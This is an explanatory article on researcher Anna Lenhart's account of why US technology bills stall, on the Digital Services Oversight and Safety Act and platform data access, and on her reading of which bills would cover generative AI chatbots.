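# Anna Lenhart on US congressional AI and technology legislation

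## Lenhart's career and her account of why technology bills stall in Congress

Anna Lenhart is a technology policy researcher and former congressional aide who studies how the United States Congress writes, or fails to write, laws on online platforms, personal data and artificial intelligence. She has helped draft bills on these subjects, tracked others, and researched how non-experts might have a say in them.

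The Carnegie Endowment's biography of Lenhart lists a degree in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon, a consultancy that set up Salesforce software for non-profits, and a master's from the University of Michigan. In 2018 and 2019 she worked in IBM's federal consulting business, where she led an AI ethics initiative and dealt with automated decision systems at agencies such as the Social Security Administration. She told Justin Hendrix in *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer* (2023) that this work convinced her the field needed laws. TechCongress, which places mid-career technologists in congressional offices as fellows, took her on for 2020. She joined Rep. David Cicilline's House antitrust subcommittee, which was investigating Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. The fellowship ended in January 2021, and about a month later she joined the staff of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts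 Democrat, as senior technology aide for the 2021–22 Congress. In March 2023 she moved to George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics (IDDP). She then took leave from the university to be a senior advisor in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in 2024 according to The Org's listing.

Her present position is less clear because her biographies differ. Stand Together's 2025 conference biography lists her as a Knight Policy Fellow, back at IDDP after her time at the White House. The Federation of American Scientists' biography, published with a June 2026 memo, describes her as an independent scholar and a PhD candidate at the University of Maryland, as does an undated page at the Knight First Amendment Institute. IDDP's page still lists her as on assignment at the White House, so it must be older than the others. She most likely returned to IDDP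 in 2025 and had left by mid-2026, but none of these pages gives a date for the change.

### How a bill becomes law

After a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, it goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. In the House, privacy and online safety bills go mainly to Energy and Commerce, and antitrust bills to Judiciary. The committee may then hold hearings, but most bills never reach a markup, the meeting where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it forward.

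In the House, the Rules Committee then usually sets the terms of debate. TechCongress (2026) explains that an open rule lets members offer any relevant amendment, a structured rule allows only those the committee has selected, and a closed rule allows none. The majority party controls the committee, so it can keep amendments it opposes off the floor. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes the votes of 60 of the 100 members. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

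Budget reconciliation is the main way around the 60-vote threshold. It lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, but the bill can include only provisions that change federal spending or revenue.

All of this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. The 117th ran through 2021 and 2022, the 118th through 2023 and 2024, and the 119th covers 2025 and 2026. A bill that has not passed by the end lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it and start over.

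### Section 230 and the "interactive computer service"

Much of the argument over platforms in these years concerned Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what somebody else posted. If a user writes a defamatory review, the injured business can sue the user but usually not the website. A second clause protects services that remove material in good faith. EViD Lab's *CONTENTR Instructions* (2023), the rules of a card game from Lenhart's research group at Maryland, call the two protections a "shield" and a "sword".

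The protection has limits. According to the same instructions to players, platforms must act on copyright complaints and must remove and report child sexual exploitation material, and a 2018 law, the Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), outlaws content that helps traffickers advertise. Defenders of Section 230, including the Cato Institute, say it removed a legal reason not to moderate at all, since before 1996 a service that edited its users' posts risked being liable as a publisher for the rest. Critics say courts have read the immunity so broadly that people with real injuries have nobody to sue.

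The statute protects any "interactive computer service" (ICS), which includes any service that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server". The phrase dates from the era of dial-up providers and bulletin boards, and it easily covers a social network. Whether it covers a chatbot matters because many later bills use it to define which companies they apply to. The immunity extends only to information that another party provided, so a company whose model composes an answer might count as an ICS and still be liable for that answer.

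When Lenhart arrived in Congress, there were dozens of bills to amend Section 230, and by early 2023 she thought the number might have passed a hundred. She and a colleague tried to shift the discussion from liability for particular posts to companies' moderation processes. Trahan's Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022 (DSOSA) came out of that effort.

### Why the bills of the 117th Congress failed

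The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), the Kids Online Safety Act and the main antitrust bills all lapsed in the 117th Congress, even though Democrats held the House, the Senate and the White House, and the antitrust investigation had just ended with some support from both parties. Lenhart explained to Hendrix why the bills failed in February 2023, a few weeks after the session closed. She said she was devastated, but she also thought the coalitions and draft texts were achievements.

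Lenhart said technology "is not a kitchen table issue". Constituents call their representatives about health care, inflation or the war in Ukraine, so members focus on those issues. She believes technology contributes to many of these problems, since monopolies raise prices and hold down wages, and online disinformation makes climate policy harder to pass. Seventeen environmental organisations endorsed DSOSA for roughly that reason. But few members could explain the connection well, and most of the public had not made it.

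Technology bills also struggle to get enough votes in the Senate. Democrats passed their large climate law of 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, through reconciliation because they could pursue many of its goals with tax incentives, which need only 50 senators and the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. Funding can achieve much less in technology policy. Congress did give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, a funding boost that helped it hire technologists. But rules on what companies may do with data, or what they must disclose, require new legal duties, and those need 60 senators and therefore Republican votes.

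Lenhart said that a handful of members from each party would all say yes if asked whether they want a comprehensive privacy law. Coalitions broke up over the details. ADPPA left its committee with almost unanimous support, but California Democrats then objected that it would override their state's privacy law. On platform transparency, members disagreed about who would supervise the disclosures. Somebody in government has to write the rules and decide who counts as a qualified researcher, and Republicans did not want to pay for a new agency or a new FTC bureau. Lenhart also saw the two parties in the House competing for credit for fixing Big Tech, which made a joint bill less attractive to both.

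Lenhart's last explanation is timing. She says a bill that needs 60 senators also needs a finished text, committed members in the right seats, aligned party leaders, a White House that asks for that particular bill, and a "catalyzing event" that makes delay embarrassing, all at the same time. One such event came in 2018, when the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Congress had no well-discussed privacy text ready, and many of the bills came afterwards. Another came in 2021, when a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked the internal documents that became known as the Facebook papers. By then Trahan had proposed a narrower research-access bill, the Social Media DATA Act, but DSOSA, the Kids Online Safety Act and the Senate's main transparency proposal did not yet exist. Lenhart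 agreed with Hendrix that the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 might have been a third such event but was not.

Lenhart also never saw the White House tell both chambers to pass a specific technology bill, although President Biden's speeches called for privacy protection and limits on advertising to children, and his staff published principles for reform. By contrast, she had seen the White House and the leaders of both parties jointly support the infrastructure law and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing.

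Lenhart's account is limited by her being a participant in the process she describes. Her theory is also hard to prove wrong, because it lists so many conditions that almost any failed bill will lack one. It is better at explaining the sequence of events. If a scandal creates only a short opening, a bill that nobody has drafted or debated beforehand will miss it, which is a reason to write bills with no immediate prospect of passing. FOSTA fits the pattern reasonably well, since Congress amended Section 230 in 2018 on a narrow subject whose harm voters could understand without explanation.

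Lenhart knew least about the influence of money. Hendrix described a friend's theory that members of Congress have little reason to settle anything because they like to raise funds both from technology companies and by campaigning against them. She found the theory interesting but replied that most of the bills were not aimed at Big Tech. ADPPA, for example, covered nearly any organisation that collects data, including non-profits. She knew that several leaders in both parties had ties to the large companies, but not how much those ties mattered. Her own two employers did not consult company lobbyists about their proposals, which kept her out of that lobbying but also left her poorly placed to judge its influence.

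### Who in Congress can check a lobbyist's claim

The lobbying Lenhart saw was a problem mainly because aides were short of time. Once a bill starts to move, company representatives ask for changes and sometimes exaggerate what a provision would do. Aides cover so many subjects that they cannot always research whether the argument is sound. Lenhart did that research on technology, but she did not think every office could do it for every issue.

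She distinguishes this from the old view that members of Congress are stupid and do not understand technology. That view was still common when she arrived, and she thinks it has since become less so. A member may understand what is at stake in a privacy bill even if nobody in the office has time to test a company's claim that compliance is impossible.

In the 1990s the House leadership under Newt Gingrich abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written technical studies for members. According to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, the same leadership cut spending on committee staff by over 20 per cent and made similar staff cuts at two support agencies, the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office. These cuts had lasting effects. Kornberg and Kinsella's *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress*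 (2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 per cent of senior congressional staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise "very important" and 24 per cent were "very satisfied" with what they had.

Congress has regained some of the capacity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has expanded its science and technology team since 2019 and gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. But demand has grown too. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes lobbyists, companies and outside groups filling the gap left by the Office of Technology Assessment. In Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going*, from March 2026, AI lobbyists said they would shift more of their attention from the White House to lawmakers, which means more arguments reaching the same aides.

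TechCongress is one response. Travis Moore, a former House staffer who had found himself "increasingly underwater" on technology questions, modelled it on a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Congress for a year, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The 2026 class has 16 fellows, who spend three weeks learning to write memos and plan hearings before they interview with offices. Equal numbers go to Democrats and Republicans. Lenhart returned that January to help teach the orientation. TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to draft the antitrust subcommittee's report on technology monopolies.

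Such programmes have drawn criticism over their funding. In October 2023 Fortune relayed a Politico finding that Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind companies sooner. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He was criticising the Horizon Institute, which is separate from TechCongress. Horizon replied that its fellowship pursues no particular policy goals, and its director said that TechCongress and others also fund congressional fellows. The objection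 still applies to any outside body that pays for people who help write laws, though splitting fellows evenly between the parties offers some protection against partisan capture.

Turnover is the more practical weakness. By the end of 2025, TechCongress had placed over 130 fellows and counted 35, about a quarter, who had become full-time congressional staff. Lenhart was one of them, but she left after two years. Moore himself says that expertise "needs to live in-house". The Federation of American Scientists proposes a permanent office to connect members with experts and keep a store of research in *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress*. A July 2026 draft bill would create a similar office, the Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) listed the draft as available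 for introduction in both chambers, so it still needed sponsors.

### Hearing from people who are not experts

Lenhart also complains that policymakers hear much more about technology from experts than from users and the public, a problem that better technical staff would not solve. Her academic work is mostly about how to change that. Preparing participants is the obvious difficulty, because a citizen panel, in which a small group of lay people deliberates on a policy question, depends on background reading, and some participants have far more time to read than others.

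Her group tried a game instead. In EViD Lab's *CONTENTR*, players first act as the policy team of a start-up social network and write its content rules. They then apply those rules as moderators to cases drawn from real life, and see how their decisions score on free expression and community safety. In her talk *Public Engagement in Social Media Policy Through Game Play* (2023), Lenhart describes nine people who played an earlier version and then sat as a day-long virtual panel on Section 230. Afterwards they could relate to a wider range of viewpoints and suggested varied policy options, which the researchers compiled into a report for lawmakers. A one-day panel of nine people is too small a test to show that a game prepares citizens better than a good briefing paper. In *CONTENTR* (2024), Lenhart, Gilbert and Shilton make a more modest case for the game as a teaching tool, based on feedback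 from three phases of testing.

Her most developed proposal concerns AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a housing voucher or bail. In *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (2026), one of ten memos from a Federation of American Scientists project on trust and fairness, she argues that people subject to such decisions should help oversee the systems, because no system can satisfy all of the several reasonable measures of fairness at once. Someone has to choose among those measures, and the choice depends on context and is not settled by statistical training.

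Her model is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which began involving patients in its work in 1988, after AIDS activists challenged the design of drug trials. It now has more than 200 patient representatives, who receive training, work as temporary government employees, and advise on questions such as how much risk symptom relief is worth. Lenhart compares judging risk tolerance to setting acceptable error rates for AI, and reporting adverse drug events to defining an AI incident. Patients usually know they are taking a drug, but job applicants may never learn that software rejected them, so recruitment would have to go through groups such as job centres and libraries.

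Lenhart acknowledges in the memo that this can go wrong. Agencies may consult people for show, conflict-of-interest rules have kept some patients from working with both the FDA and drug companies, and patients have complained that they cannot tell whether their advice changed anything. She only partly answers the objection that a few individuals cannot speak for a whole community, saying that the FDA's patient representatives tend to be active in patient networks and bring other people's experience with them. She wants any pilot to evaluate how much the representatives influence final decisions.

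She would start with federal purchasing, through the General Services Administration, and with the standards work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology once it reaches specific uses such as hiring. She also supplies a clause, adapted from a 2012 drug law, that Congress could insert into future AI bills. The pilots could begin without it. The FDA's programme ran for more than two decades, largely directed by the agency's own leaders, before Congress wrote it into statute.

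## The Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act and researcher access to platform data

DSOSA grew out of an attempt by Lenhart and a colleague to shift Congress's attention from liability for particular posts to how companies moderate content. She told Hendrix that liability is "tricky for a wide range of reasons", whereas moderation is a series of algorithms, people and design choices that a company can improve. She wanted companies to write rules based on stated values, apply them well, and think about the risks to society and how to reduce them, but she was not asking them to remove more posts or fewer.

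Outsiders need to be able to check that work, but by 2021 they had already lost some of their access. Persily (2021) told a Senate committee that the Cambridge Analytica scandal had led Facebook to close some of the software channels outsiders used to get its data. A Cambridge University researcher had passed the data to the consultancy, and Persily said the scandal still cast a shadow over every academic attempt to get platform data. When Lenhart first asked public interest groups for help with a research-access bill, many had never considered whether researchers should have such data, or how to reconcile access with privacy and constitutional rights.

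### The Social Media DATA Act

Trahan introduced the *Social Media DATA Act* in May 2021. It dealt mainly with advertising. Any consumer website or app that sold advertising and had more than 100 million monthly users would have had to keep a searchable library of its advertisements, open to academic researchers and the FTC. The library would cover every advertiser that spent $500 or more in a year. It would show each advertisement's content, price, targeting method, intended audience and actual audience. Platforms would have to calculate both audiences by the same method, so researchers could check, for example, whether a job advertisement aimed at everyone had mainly reached men.

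For other kinds of data, the bill only set up a working group of researchers, companies and advocates, which would have a year to recommend what else academics should see. The FTC would hire two or three privacy and technology experts to lead it. The bill authorised $2 million a year for two years. Rebekah Tromble, who directs the institute Lenhart later joined, called the bill "a great first step" in a tweet quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Document*. ProPublica's *H.R.3451* (2021) lists 23 cosponsors, all Democrats, and LegiScan's *Social Media DATA Act* (2021) records that the bill died in committee.

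### What DSOSA would have required

In February 2022 Trahan introduced a much larger bill, DSOSA, with two other Democrats, Adam Schiff and Sean Casten. Lenhart says she "worked on" it in Trahan's office. DSOSA kept the advertising library, settled some questions that the earlier bill had left to a working group, and gave the rest to a new regulator.

The *Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022* would have created a Bureau of Digital Services Oversight and Safety inside the FTC. The bill called for at least 500 positions, including 80 technologists, 15 constitutional lawyers and 80 "sociotechnical experts", ranging from statisticians to child development scholars. It let the bureau's director hire outside the civil service rules. It authorised $500 million a year, 250 times the annual sum in the DATA Act, though Congress would still have had to approve the money separately.

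A company's duties would depend on its size, and each tier would add to the one below.

| Type of service | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting service | Stores users' material; owner has annual sales or a market value above $2.5 million | Publish its rules and their past versions; issue a transparency report at least once a year |
| Covered platform | Spreads users' material to the public; 10 million monthly US users | Let users appeal; give data to certified researchers; describe its data to the FTC every year |
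| Large covered platform | 66 million monthly US users | Quarterly transparency reports; yearly risk assessment and audit; advertising library; feed of widely seen posts; recommendations that do not use personal data |

The bill defines a hosting service as a kind of interactive computer service, so its reach over chatbots depends on that older term.

The transparency reports would cover how many posts and accounts a company had acted against and why, how it had found them, how often governments had asked for removals, and which languages its moderators spoke. They would also include estimates of how many users had seen material that broke the rules and of whether the company's recommendation system had shown it to them. Users would have at least six months to appeal a covered platform's removal of their post or account, and software alone could not normally decide the appeal.

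The risk assessment comes closest to Lenhart's idea of moderation as a process. At least once a year, a large platform would have to examine whether its service spreads illegal content or goods, whether it discriminates, and whether malfunction or manipulation could harm public health, children, elections or vulnerable groups. It would then report to the FTC what it had done about each risk. The bill's examples include testing a product before release, changing the recommendation system, training moderators better, and convening citizen panels like the one Lenhart's research group tried. An independent auditor would check whether the company had fully described its known risks and taken the measures it reported.

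This part does not require platforms to adopt any particular measure. The bureau's advice on good practice would be non-binding and would have to aim for content neutrality. A company would break the law mainly by failing to report or by reporting falsely, since any untrue statement of a material fact would count as a violation. On a plain reading, a platform could comply by admitting to a serious risk and accurately describing a weak response to it. The design keeps the government out of decisions about particular speech, but any improvement would depend on auditors, researchers and companies' desire to avoid embarrassment.

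The public would also have seen less than Rep. Lori Trahan's office suggested. Its *Fact Sheet* says companies would "publish" risk assessments and mitigation reports. Under the bill text, companies would send those reports to the FTC, where they would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the public would get the FTC's annual overview of the risks.

Under the bill, the FTC would treat a violation as a breach of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices and apply the penalties already in the FTC Act. The bill set no fine of its own. Companies could not use Section 230 as a defence.

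### Who could see the data, and on what terms

In *User Privacy vs Platform Transparency* (2022), the Stanford Center for Internet and Society asked whether access to platform data is only for academics or also for journalists and civil society groups, and whether the university researchers behind Cambridge Analytica would have qualified.

Under DSOSA, the FTC would approve a host organisation, which must be a university or a charitable non-profit able to keep data secure. It would then certify individual researchers affiliated with that host. A journalist could therefore qualify through a non-profit newsroom but not through a commercial newspaper. Researchers would promise not to identify the people in the data or publish personal information, to accept limits on commercial use, and to make their results public. A host's approval would last three years and a researcher's certificate one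 year, and the FTC could revoke either.

Requiring a university post would not have excluded a researcher like the one in the Cambridge Analytica case. The protection would come from the host's review of each project, the commercial limits and the threat of losing access.

The bill does not say exactly what researchers would see. It gives the FTC two years to write rules and a long list of data to consider:

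- companies' internal studies and the metrics they use to judge success
- moderation decisions and the materials used to train moderators
- how many people saw or shared a piece of content, with demographic breakdowns
- archives of removed posts, fake accounts and influence operations
- what an algorithm is built to optimise, and descriptions of the datasets behind it

The more sensitive the data, the more safeguards it would carry and the fewer people would receive it. The FTC would also consider when to review a paper before publication to check whether it exposed a user or a trade secret. That could reassure companies, but it would give a government agency early access to research that is supposed to be independent.

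Certified researchers could also gather data without the platform's cooperation. The bill would protect them from liability for setting up research accounts or collecting data from consenting users through a browser extension, even if the platform's terms forbid it.

### Support, and the dispute over who would run it

*Supporting Quotes*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, includes endorsements from groups such as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Jonathan Greenblatt of the Anti-Defamation League said government cannot hold technology companies accountable unless it also funds enforcement. Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses companies on privacy and free expression, welcomed the bill but expected to "fine-tune the details".

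DSOSA went to three House committees and lapsed at the end of the 117th Congress. *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023) does not list it among the bills that members had reintroduced by October 2023, but it covers only bills with some bearing on generative AI.

The text of DSOSA supports Lenhart's view that disclosure needs a government body to run it. Nearly every duty in the bill begins with an instruction to the FTC to issue regulations, and someone would then have to read the reports and make sure they protected users' privacy. Lenhart told Hendrix that many Republicans also wanted to see how platforms make decisions but had not settled on a method, and that the House's budget disputes in early 2023 made a new bureau almost a "non-starter".

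The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), a Senate bill, avoided part of this problem by dividing the work between existing agencies. Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar introduced it with Republican Rob Portman in 2021. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the National Science Foundation would approve university researchers' proposals and the FTC would set privacy and security standards. Platforms would have to supply data only if the request was feasible, proportionate and not an "undue burden". PATA supports Lenhart's claim that some public body has to do the work, but suggests it need not be a new bureau of 500 people. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in 2023.

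### Privacy, secrecy and cost

In *Researcher Access to Social Media Data*, Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen (2024) describe the two most common objections to access. Researchers might handle personal data irresponsibly, and companies regard their data and algorithms as trade secrets. They look for a way to address these objections in the rules for sharing clinical trial data, which is also commercially valuable and contains facts about private individuals.

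DSOSA would require platforms to remove identifying details from non-public posts, health and biometric information, and anything about children under 13. Researchers could not see precise locations, and people whose profiles have no public content could opt out. These protections are substantial, but people can sometimes be identified from data without names, and the bill relies partly on researchers' promises not to try to identify them.

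Much of *Defending Data* (2023), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), concerns the danger that police could obtain users' data from researchers when the law would have made it harder to get from the platform. CDT recommended barring law enforcement agencies from qualifying as researchers and closing gaps in the Stored Communications Act, which governs disclosure of electronic messages and records. DSOSA already said that no subpoena or court order could force a researcher to give platform data to a government body, but whether a researcher could do so voluntarily would depend on the confidentiality rules that the FTC wrote.

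Lenhart heard different complaints from companies, which told her that the proposals were too complicated, that they lacked the data or systems, and that smaller firms could not afford to comply. The bill's size tiers address the last point fairly well. The bill also directs the FTC to consider technical feasibility, and it exempts platforms from collecting anything new for the advertising library or the feed of popular posts. But it does little to reduce the cost to the government, which was the Republicans' main complaint.

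### The European law as an opening

In February 2023 Lenhart thought that the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) would soon weaken the companies' arguments. The act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess risks, publish reports and, under Article 40, give data to vetted researchers. These duties were due to take effect in stages, and Lenhart told Hendrix that each stage gave Americans a chance to press the same companies for matching US disclosures. She said the opportunity would last one or two years. She wanted to begin with user numbers, which the DSA had just required the platforms to report for Europe.

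Lenhart knew that asking companies to volunteer would sound naive, but she gave three reasons why this time might differ. A company that already produces a disclosure in Europe cannot easily claim that it is impossible, and producing one for the United States costs only a little more. Companies also dislike following many different transparency laws, so with California legislating too, some might adopt the European format early and lobby for similar rules. Finally, firms that disclose voluntarily have a reason to ask Congress to require the same of their competitors, which splits the industry's opposition. She said this last pattern had occurred before in product safety.

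The two years passed without a matching federal law, and the evidence from researchers since then is mostly discouraging. Lukito and Dowling (2025), in *There is More Online Election Discourse than Ever, But Researchers See Less*, describe American campaigns producing a massive amount of online material while researchers see less and less of it. An essay discussed in Political Communication Report's *Letter from the Editor* (2026) accuses technology companies of "selective compliance" and finds that the EU and the UK have better data access than the poorer countries it calls the Global Majority. Companies seem to have limited their disclosures to the places that could demand them, which is close to the opposite of what Lenhart hoped for.

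Even in Europe, the DSA has only partly reopened election research, Darius, Breuer and colleagues argue in *Election research in the age of regulated data access* (2026), because platforms apply it differently, the eligibility rules are restrictive, and much political advertising and campaigning remains hard to study. This weakens Lenhart's first reason, since a company can still point to the trouble it has had in Europe. But she was describing an opportunity, and she said it would need a strategic push from advocates, agencies and Congress. The outcome shows that the DSA did not bring US disclosure by itself, but it is weaker evidence about what a coordinated campaign might have achieved.

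### Research across borders

Separate national access laws can also make it unclear whose data rights apply to a post and which country's researchers should receive it. Lenhart gave Hendrix the example of an Instagram photograph of herself and her German exchange student.

She proposed letting researchers from the United States and partner countries study platforms across all of those countries at once. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace was already planning shared facilities for this, called the Institute for Research on the Information Environment. Trahan and Cicilline wrote an amendment directing the State Department to start multilateral agreements that would harmonise privacy, data and research ethics laws among countries that might share such facilities. The House included it as section 5860 of its version of the annual defence bill. The amendment was a modest start, since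 it required only negotiations and imposed nothing on platforms. The negotiations would have been hard because the United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law to harmonise with Europe's.

### Terms of service that software can read

The Terms-of-service Labeling, Design and Readability Act, or TLDR Act, would make commercial websites and apps put a short summary at the top of their terms of service. In *The TLDR Act*, Lenhart (2023) argues that researchers should care more about section 2(e), which directs the FTC to require electronic tags next to key clauses. She advised on an earlier version of the bill while working for Trahan.

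The tags would let software find the same clause in thousands of documents. They are modelled on a Securities and Exchange Commission initiative that made companies' financial disclosures machine-readable. Lenhart mentions Open Terms Archive, a project whose volunteers organise websites' terms by hand to spot changes that companies might not want noticed. With standard tags, the volunteers could cover many more services. Other groups could build browser extensions that warn users when a site records audio, or keep up-to-date tables comparing Uber's terms with Lyft's. DSOSA would similarly have required tags in platforms' content rules.

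Lenhart also hoped the tags would help people study the moderation policies and protections for children that she expected the DSA to bring into terms of service. The *Terms-of-service Labeling, Design, and Readability Act* (2025) requires tags only for the items that belong in the summary, such as sensitive data, users' legal liabilities, past versions and recent data breaches. The bill allows the FTC to add moderation rules to that list but does not require it to.

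Unlike DSOSA, the TLDR Act has a Republican sponsor, Sen. Bill Cassidy, and it needs no new bureau. Cassidy, Trahan and Sen. Ben Ray Luján reintroduced it in 2023 and again in March 2025, when the Senate version went to the Commerce Committee.

### Disclosure about AI models

In October 2023, Lenhart reviewed the transparency and risk assessment bills of the 117th Congress and found that none had specific rules for general-purpose AI on training data or red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). She added that the researcher-access bills "all focused on social media".

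DSOSA did list red teaming as one way to reduce risk and direct the FTC to consider giving researchers descriptions of the datasets used to develop a platform's models. But both provisions concerned platforms that spread users' posts, so Lenhart's finding about general-purpose AI still holds. In the following Congress, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that would give researchers the data "necessary to evaluate A.I. model performance". It was an outline without legal language, and Lenhart noted beside it that she was "really excited to see that text".

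Some outside testing of AI models already happens without a law. METR, a non-profit, has evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI and publishes reports on its evaluations. But the companies give that access voluntarily and choose who receives it. For platform data, DSOSA would have given that choice to the FTC.

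## Which bills would cover generative AI: her analyses of the 117th and 118th Congresses

In March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that lawmakers were struggling to understand AI. It bothered Lenhart that press coverage claimed nobody in Congress had proposed a law to protect people from AI or curb its possible dangers. She explains in *Federal AI Legislation* (2023) that members had already written many bills on how companies process data. Generative AI tools, which produce new text, images or video from patterns in existing material, process large amounts of data.

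On 12 April she circulated a Google document listing bills from the 117th Congress that might apply to generative AI tools. Two former TechCongress fellows, B Cavello and Eleanor Tursman, helped her start it, and current and former congressional staff added to it over the following weeks. Later that month, in *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI*, Lenhart (2023) asked the public to contribute as well. She had told Hendrix that technology bills often need a "catalyzing event", and she thought the sudden arrival of these tools might be one. If so, Congress would need to know which existing bills already dealt with the risks and which definitions needed changing.

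The list became a report in June. It sorts 32 bills into five categories:

- new agencies to oversee platforms or data: 3
- risk assessment and transparency: 11
- data protection: 11
- product design, such as manipulative interfaces and parental controls: 6
- competition: 2

The figures add up to 33 because the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) appears under both transparency and product design. Lenhart left out bills on intellectual property, the semiconductor supply chain, media literacy, financial services, the workforce and national security. She also left out state laws, privacy bills for single sectors such as health, and most of the many bills to amend Section 230.

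The 32 bills in the report disprove the claim that Congress had proposed nothing, but a reader could accept the whole list and still think Congress was unprepared. None of the bills reached the president, and by Lenhart's reading, several would have affected chatbots only indirectly, through the social networks that carry their output.

### Reading a bill for coverage

Most of these bills do not mention generative AI, so Lenhart had to work out whether they would apply to it. Her method has four steps:

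1. Find the definition of who must comply, usually under a term such as "covered platform" or "covered entity".
2. Follow its cross-references and exceptions. A definition may borrow "interactive computer service" (ICS) from Section 230 and then exempt some companies. Lenhart used termtabs.com, Marissa Gerchick's interactive tool for exploring the definitions in technology bills.
3. Ask whether a standalone chatbot meets every part of the definition. A chatbot inside a social network is an easier case, because the network may already qualify.
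4. Work out which duties follow, and whether they make sense. A duty to report how many posts a company has removed means little if it hosts no posts.

A few words can decide the answer, as these bills from the 117th Congress show.

| Bill | Deciding words | Lenhart's reading for a standalone chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act | "an online platform that connects to the internet" and that minors are likely to use | Probably covers it |
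| Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act | "used or reasonably likely to be used by children or minors" | Probably covers many, because pupils use them for schoolwork |
| Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act | "provides a community forum for user generated content" | The company could argue that it has no forum |
| Social Media Privacy Protection and Consumer Rights Act | A public website or app "and" a list that includes search engines | Perhaps only if courts treat it as a search engine |
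| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Users mainly interact with content from other users | Probably does not cover it |

Lenhart describes these readings as her best understanding "based on congressional intent". Intent is a weak guide because members introduced most of the bills before ChatGPT existed and could hardly have had a view on it. No court has interpreted the bills either, because they never became law. The readings are more useful as drafting advice, because they show sponsors which words a judge would find unclear.

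### DSOSA with and without the chatbot

Lenhart had to read DSOSA two ways, because it applies only to interactive computer services and courts had not decided whether a chatbot is one.

If the bill does not cover a chatbot such as ChatGPT, its maker, OpenAI, would have no duties under the bill, but large social networks such as Facebook would still have to consider the effects of ChatGPT's output on their services. Their yearly risk assessments would cover manipulation of the service, including "coordinated, automated, or other exploitation", and Lenhart expected many of them to include misinformation that people create at scale with generative AI. The networks would also have to assess any generative AI in their own services.

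If the chatbot is an ICS, Lenhart says its maker might face all of DSOSA's duties, depending on its size. But the bill's higher tiers also require that a service spread users' material to the public. A chatbot stores prompts but normally shows its answers only to the person who asked. A chatbot with 100 million American users could therefore be an ICS and still have only the lowest tier's duties, which do not include researcher access or risk assessment.

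### Prompts, inferences and refusals

The ICS question does not arise for most of the privacy bills. They apply to companies that hold personal data, so coverage depends on whether a user's prompts count as personal data. Lenhart thought they usually would, because a company can generally link them to an account or a device. A company that truly separated prompts from users might fall outside some of the bills.

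Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act would impose a duty to secure "individual identifying data" and a duty of loyalty in how a company uses it. Lenhart reasons that a prompt is identifying data and that a chatbot uses it to compose an answer, so an answer that caused the user foreseeable and material physical or financial harm would be illegal. On this reading, a privacy bill would also work as a product safety rule. However, the duty of loyalty also requires that the use benefit the company to the user's detriment, a condition Lenhart leaves out. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice by mistake, its maker can reply that it gained nothing. The argument is stronger where the company profits from the harm, for example if it earns a commission when its chatbot steers people towards bad loans.

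Developers train models largely on public web pages, and many privacy bills exempt public information. The exemption in one Republican bill, the SAFE DATA Act, clearly includes anything posted publicly on a social network, however sensitive. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), by contrast, would protect "any inference made exclusively from multiple independent sources of publicly available information" if it revealed sensitive facts about a person. If a chatbot inferred someone's illness from scattered public posts, the bill would cover that output. It is less clear whether the clause would cover a detail the model repeated from a single public page, since that is not an inference from several sources.

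ADPPA would also forbid discriminatory uses of data and make larger companies assess the harms of their algorithms. Axios (2023) likewise read the bill's definition of "covered algorithms" as including AI.

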